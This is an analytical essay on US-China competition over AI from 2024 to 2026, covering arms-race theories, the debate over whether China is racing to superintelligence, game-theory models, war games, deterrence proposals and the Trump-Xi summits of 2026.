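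*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, distinguishes a latent race over resources such as chips, computing power and talent, a conventional race over weapons, and an existential race that governments describe as a matter of survival. It finds all three between the United States and China, but mainly the latent race, which fits the dispute over chip exports. It also argues that calling the competition an arms race helps to produce one. That is plausible when officials use the phrase to ask for money, but Chinese and American budgets grew at very different rates while politicians in both countries used similar language.

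### Chinese accounts of the security dilemma

Chinese scholars also use John Herz's idea of the security dilemma. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, argues that the competition over AI shows many of its features, including the lack of any binding treaty on the technology. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points to American export controls, the blacklisting of Chinese firms and the White House's declared aim of winning the AI race. Xiao writes that China's programmes "prompted" American caution, but treats American measures as attempts at containment. The paper describes a dilemma that affects both sides, yet almost all its examples of harm come from the American side. Chinese and American respondents judged motives in much the same way in survey experiments by Kertzer and colleagues.

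In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University is more willing to attribute ambition to both countries. He writes that new deployments by one side press the other into spending as much or more, so that both may "win the race but lose security". He thinks this is worse than a security dilemma because each country wants to use AI to shift the balance in its favour, not merely preserve what it has. This is close to Liff and Ikenberry's distinction between frightened states and states with a real conflict of interest. If Qi is right, assurances like those in the Pentagon's preface will not be enough.

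Qi is most concerned about nuclear weapons. AI that can find hidden missiles might tempt the stronger side to strike first, and a weaker side that doubted its missiles would survive might fire them early. Even without a machine deciding to launch, the danger could come from faulty data or a biased analysis that reaches a leader through many ordinary channels.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

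On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted this position for itself in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, and Britain and France had done the same. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. That month the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva.

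Chinese specialists had reached a similar view by themselves, although the order of events suggests that China accepted an American proposal. Between 2020 and 2022, some of the writers in Bresnick's sample were already warning against using AI in nuclear command or early warning because nobody could explain how it reached its conclusions. The public record does not show whether American officials had read these articles. Officials who believed that China did not care about such risks would have had little reason to ask about them. The case suggests only that the two governments found a shared worry by talking, and that a rival's specialist journals would have been a good place to look for it beforehand.

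The agreement required little change from either government, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It has no means of verification, and it does not cover AI that helps detect an attack or find the other side's missiles. It also did not immediately improve relations between the two militaries. In the same month the Chinese military refused a meeting with the American defence secretary, and soon afterwards it ignored a call request from the most senior American officer.

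Lower-level contacts continued that year. In June 2024 the two defence ministries held the first meeting of a working group on terms and translations, to better understand each other's security vocabulary. Xiao calls the nuclear agreement a precedent for others. As a next step, Qi has suggested a crisis channel that officials would use only to establish whether an AI failure was real, how far it had spread and whether someone had faked it, leaving the question of blame until later.

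## The argument over a race to superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a "Manhattan Project-like program". Three days earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as a capable person, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Americans have argued since then about whether China is trying to build either. If China is not, an American crash programme could persuade it to start.

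### What Washington published

The Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The Commission did not name a sum. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Garrison Lovely, a journalist, soon objected that the Commission had given hardly any evidence for this claim.

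In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence, partly because a comfortable lead would leave time to make the technology safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he assumed China would not go to war to stop an American monopoly and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

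In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best public one, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of the earlier model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and failed experiments. On 27 January Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a comparison others had used for AlphaGo's effect on China.

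Americans drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's model, and most of those who argued about it kept their earlier recommendations. Some thought it proved that export controls had failed, because a Chinese company had done so well with restricted chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the general fall in prices, and that the controls now mattered more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was getting chips, not raising money, which gives Amodei's side some support.

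DeepSeek also affected American spending less than American speeches. Microsoft had announced on 3 January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, and OpenAI and its partners announced a plan for up to $500 billion the day after R1 came out. The companies must have prepared both announcements before anyone in Washington was worried about DeepSeek.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It listed more than 90 measures to loosen regulation, speed up building data centres and power plants, and sell American AI abroad. In the preface Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan had no budget of its own and did not make superintelligence a goal.

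That November Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which would use government supercomputers and data to speed up scientific research and depended on money from Congress. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project, a comparison the Commission had made for a different programme. In December another order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. American policy in these years therefore mostly aimed to remove obstacles for companies. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump declaring in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but he had not started a government programme to win the race.

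### What Beijing published

China's main AI policy of the period was AI Plus, a campaign to spread the technology through the economy. Premier Li Qiang introduced the name in March 2024, eight months before the Commission's proposal, so AI Plus cannot have been a reply to it. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the use of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and listed fields for adoption ranging from scientific research and manufacturing to public administration. Its plan gave no spending total and did not mention superintelligence as an aim.

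In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Li presented an action plan for global AI governance in Shanghai. He proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and the plan included promises of help for developing countries. Work on the plan must have begun before the American one appeared, though the timing made it look like an answer to Trump. A ministry needs more than three days to draft and clear such a document, though Li may have sharpened his speech to suit the occasion. The organizers had fixed the date of the Shanghai conference long before, and China had published an earlier set of proposals on the same subject in October 2023.

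China's March 2026 five-year plan treats AI mainly as a tool for industry and government, and continues the push for domestic chips and software.

| Document | Date | Money | Is AGI or superintelligence the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission's report | November 2024 | Asked for multi-year contracts, with no sum | Yes, AGI |
| American AI Action Plan | July 2025 | None of its own | No, general dominance in AI |
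| Chinese global governance plan | July 2025 | None | No, international rules and access |
| AI Plus | August 2025 | No total | No, widespread use |
| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | Depended on Congress | No, faster science |
| Chinese five-year plan | March 2026 | No total for AI | Not a headline aim |

Chinese documents are harder to classify than the table suggests. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean AI with general uses. A month later the city of Beijing issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* too. An American who read "AGI" in the translation could conclude that China's leaders had announced a race to AGI in 2023, while a Chinese official might have been thinking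 of a Chinese equivalent of ChatGPT.

### The case that China is not racing

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has gone furthest, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval and add that they see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also do not find China, at least in public, talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first.

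Chinese leaders' statements to their own officials support those who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, and the official summary stressed self-reliance and practical application. Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers' priorities to Congress in much the same way. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), constraints on the industry and the government's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discussed why the two countries' approaches differ.

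On this view, Americans are mirror imaging. Their own companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, so Americans assume any serious competitor must want it too. The comparison with the Manhattan Project encourages this assumption, because in that race the United States feared a German bomb programme that turned out to be far behind.

If Americans projected the pursuit of superintelligence onto Beijing, they were projecting the aim of a few laboratories in California. The Commission shared that aim, but no American government had adopted it as national policy. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, which a government in a desperate race would be unlikely to do.

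### The case that China is racing, or would hide it

Some Chinese companies want superintelligence. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's destination. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence was the final goal. China's government has great influence over such companies, so its own silence about superintelligence may not mean much. In 2025 the press reported that the authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, which suggests that officials thought these people knew something worth protecting.

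It would also be normal for China to keep a superintelligence programme secret. The United States hid the original Manhattan Project from almost everyone, including most members of Congress, and China keeps its military strategy secret today. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power would have good reason to talk publicly about AI for farms and hospitals instead. AI Plus could even help, because the data centres, power stations and engineers China uses for civilian AI would be available for a crash programme later.

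China also does not have to copy an American idea to want powerful AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that states are investing in AI because it can greatly increase their power. Michaela Dodge also helped write the 2021 attack on the "action-reaction" account of the Cold War, and the reasoning is similar: a rival with its own reasons to build will not stop because America does.

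This is a serious argument, but its claim about hiding has the same weakness as the missile gap estimates and Team B's report. Someone who counts Chinese statements about superintelligence as proof of a race, and silence as proof of a secret race, cannot find out if they are wrong.

### The companies

A third group thinks the competition is mainly between companies, which bring up China when they want something from the government. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidized and state-controlled, and asked Washington to override US states' AI laws and protect companies' right to train models on copyrighted material. It warned that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, writing in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate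 American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They compare such lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's missile estimates would be one example.

The companies cited China in support of different policies, though, so officials could learn little from their arguments except that mentioning China was useful. Anthropic cited China in favour of strict chip controls, while Nvidia opposed the controls, which hurt its business. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, and blamed American regulation and energy costs.

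The lobbying cannot explain all of American policy either. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, a week before the panic over DeepSeek and nearly two months before OpenAI's submission. His administration already favoured deregulation, and the companies' talk of a race gave it a patriotic reason to pursue it.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, who helped translate China's 2017 plan, says the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins came partly from thinking about how to control computing power. He writes that it spread among American policymakers and think tanks until many saw any Chinese gain in the competition as an American loss. Some of these people had no financial interest in the idea. A company may also sincerely fear China and profit from saying so, just as Feigenbaum may have sincerely feared Japan.

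Chinese AI firms also compete brutally with one another, as Lin (2026) describes in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. This competition could produce very capable models quickly even if the government had no plan to reach superintelligence. An American observer who looked only at the models would find it hard to tell whether such a plan existed.

### Evidence that could settle it

Statements will not decide the matter, because all three groups can explain them. What Beijing does with scarce resources is more useful.

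| Evidence | If Beijing is racing to superintelligence | If it is not | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | It takes the best foreign chips it can get and gives them to a few laboratories | It favours Chinese suppliers and spreads chips among many users | It steered companies away from the H200 |
| Publication | Leading laboratories stop releasing their models | They go on giving models away | They were still releasing open models |
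| Money | A large budget for one programme | Funds for many firms and uses | No such single budget |
| Military purchases | Requests for very general systems | Requests for tools with one job | Mostly small requests for particular tools |

China's policy on Nvidia's H200 chips is the best test of whether it is racing to superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the others, would want every H200 it could buy, even if its own chip makers lost customers. Beijing has instead steered companies away from the chip. It seems to value self-reliance in ten years over computing power now, which fits a long competition much better than a sprint.

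This evidence can still mislead. China may be holding back because it cannot race yet. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan for AI and cloud computing over three years, about $17 billion a year, when Microsoft alone was spending nearly five times as much. A company short of chips will work on efficiency and practical uses whatever it would like to build. The decisive test would come if Chinese chips became good and plentiful and the government had to choose between sharing them out and concentrating them. A secret military programme might also be too small to show up in purchases, though a training run on the American scale would need a data centre and a power supply that satellites could see.

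Judging the companies' part in the race requires different evidence, mainly about timing. If American firms had raised their spending after Chinese releases, rivalry between countries would explain some of the increase that rivalry between firms does not. But the spending announcements of January 2025 came too early to be a response to those releases, and the larger increase had followed ChatGPT, an American product. The public evidence suggests that the American companies were racing mostly against each other, that some Chinese companies also wanted to build superintelligence, and that the Chinese government had not organized a programme to do so. The judgement about the Chinese government is the least certain, and could be out of date within a year.

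### Race models and games

Researchers at RAND have used game theory to work out what such beliefs would lead governments to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, uses the best-known game, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A small example with invented payoffs shows how much depends on what a government wants. Each number is how good the result is for the state making the choice.

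| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, for a state that wants to dominate | 4 | 1 |
| Race, for a state that only fears losing | 2 | 1 |

The state that wants to dominate should race whatever it believes about its rival, since racing gives it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The fearful state's best choice depends on what its rival will do, because it would rather hold back if the rival does. Let q be the chance that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so the fearful state should hold back if q is more than one half.

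Suppose both states are fearful, but each puts the chance that the other will hold back at only 40 per cent. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 1.2 and racing 1.4, so both race. Each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both held back, and each can cite the other's programme as proof that it judged correctly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall and colleagues fear this outcome. If China wants to dominate, holding back would leave the United States with 0, which is what the other camp fears.

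The risk of losing control of the technology can make restraint the better choice. If each government subtracted 2 points from its payoff for racing to account for this danger, the ambitious state would get 2 or −1 from racing, and would do better to hold back in both columns. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model. Mutual sabotage is the main outcome until the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with harmful goals, which could make cooperation worthwhile. But both governments have to believe in the danger, because if only one does, its rival still has every reason to race.

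Games with human players can show how people behave when they do not calculate like this. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere developed, each team plays a government, such as the American or Chinese, or a company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that there are usually four teams and a full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that his team had tried to shorten it further but "it just doesn't work". They also made an online version but learn more from games in person.

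Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Races made the simulated world unstable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Stealing or protecting the technology mattered a great deal. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

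The Paris game can't show whether a chip ban would bring war closer, because the moderator decided that it would. The findings from the 43 games are the recollections of people who ran them, and no comparison group played under different rules. Western players playing China may also act on their own idea of China, a long-standing problem in the Pentagon's war games. The games are better evidence about the players themselves. When people who know a good deal about AI and government play against a rival for a few hours, they tend to start racing and then look for a way to stop.

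*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on several sessions of a RAND crisis exercise called Two Moonshots. A researcher plays the president's national security adviser, and the participants work out what the crisis means for the United States and how to respond. Such an exercise can show where American officials would be unprepared, but it cannot help establish whether China is racing, because the scenario's writers must decide that in advance.

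### Threatening sabotage

Several proposals for keeping the peace depend on each government reading the other correctly. The most discussed is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which appeared in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman, had been warning about China since 2017. The three opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, partly because they expected China to respond.

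"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, if one state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might first secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the building if those failed. The paper argues that states will not make such a bid because they know their rivals can do this.

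Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims. Broadly, these are that a state would fear a rival's superintelligence enough to act, that it would risk war over it, and that the rival would back down. If each claim independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 34 per cent. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would risk war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a data centre that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed.

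The threat of sabotage also depends on noticing in time that a rival is close to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI as they count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Suppose the rival has a 5 per cent chance of being close in any year. An intelligence service detects this 90 per cent of the time, but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years when the rival is not close. Over a hundred years it would raise an average of 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false. The KGB's method of counting lit windows in London was less reliable than this. If a state carried out sabotage after every alarm, most of its attacks would hit ordinary research.

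An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear deterrence is the wrong model because a state that comes second to superintelligence may never get the chance to respond, as a nuclear state can after a first strike. Washington and Beijing could then enter a "suicide region", in which both know that the technology is unsafe but still hurry to use it because they fear each other more. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly warned that officials might accept a large risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Both arguments assume that the lead would be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon thinks that nuclear states could thwart even a superintelligence with countermeasures. If he is right and governments believe him, much of the reason to race disappears. In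 the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could make relations more stable, while Miles Brundage argues that unrestrained competition invites disaster.

### Promising restraint

Another way to avoid a preventive attack is for the leader to convince its rival that it would not abuse its lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could do this and acknowledge the difficulties. A promise is convincing only if the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it. If dominating the world were worth 100 to an aggressive government and the damage to its reputation were only 10, it would make the same promise as a peaceful government and break it once it had the technology. Chinese officials would therefore learn nothing from the promise.

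Even if Beijing trusted one American president, it would also have to trust the next, and believe that neither would be tempted by a kind of power no leader has ever held. American analysts faced the same problem with the Soviet Union, whose missiles they could photograph but whose intentions they had to infer.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that might help a little alone and more together. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The American government could limit who may use the most powerful systems, and for what, and tighten the rules on going to war. Other ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet, such as systems that lose their abilities automatically. China is unlikely to be fully reassured if it is sure that America will get a decisive weapon and use it. In practice, Chinese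 officials would be uncertain on both points, and a modest reduction in their fear might be enough to keep them from starting a war.

Governments also have to decide whose statements represent a rival's policy. Beijing might take an American company's talk of superintelligence as national policy, just as Chinese military researchers saw Google's AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. It might also discount a president's assurance if American laboratories were promising investors the opposite.

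Two other RAND proposals require less insight into the rival. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats of preventive war, along with greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses on avoiding disaster whatever course the technology takes, by making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against new Chinese weapons. This plan would be useful whether or not China was racing, a large advantage while nobody can be sure. But some of those defences would look threatening to Beijing, so the security dilemma would remain.

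### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between the spring and November of 2026, first in Beijing, then in Washington and Shenzhen. The Washington visit, in late September, produced plans to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and cover both risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

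The White House said that the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also attributes this to the White House, and Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The agreement made the word a less reliable sign of racing in Chinese documents, since after September 2026 an official could use it for a chatbot simply because Trump liked the term.

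In Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi repeated his case for cooperation before their next meeting, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

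They nevertheless agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence, with great interest on both sides, but had not discussed a definition. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

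As Bessent describes it, this goes much further than the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons. Taken literally, it would restrict the autonomous drones that both armed forces are buying. It probably means something looser, since a general who sets a drone's mission in advance has also taken part in the decision. Like the Lima agreement, it does not provide for inspections.

Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the leaders holding hands and hugging briefly, but found the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, quotes analysts who expect the new curbs to test the truce. The meetings made the two leaders friendlier but did not change the American belief that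 China must be kept behind, which Beijing calls containment.

Neither government's public account of the other changed much during the year. Trump still talked of being ahead of China, and Xi still presented China as the more responsible power. The incident channel is the best sign that their private views changed, because a government sets one up only if it thinks the other may have an accident and would tell the truth about it. Outsiders will not know for some time whether officials use it. Trump and Xi planned to meet once more in 2026, at a summit in the United States.
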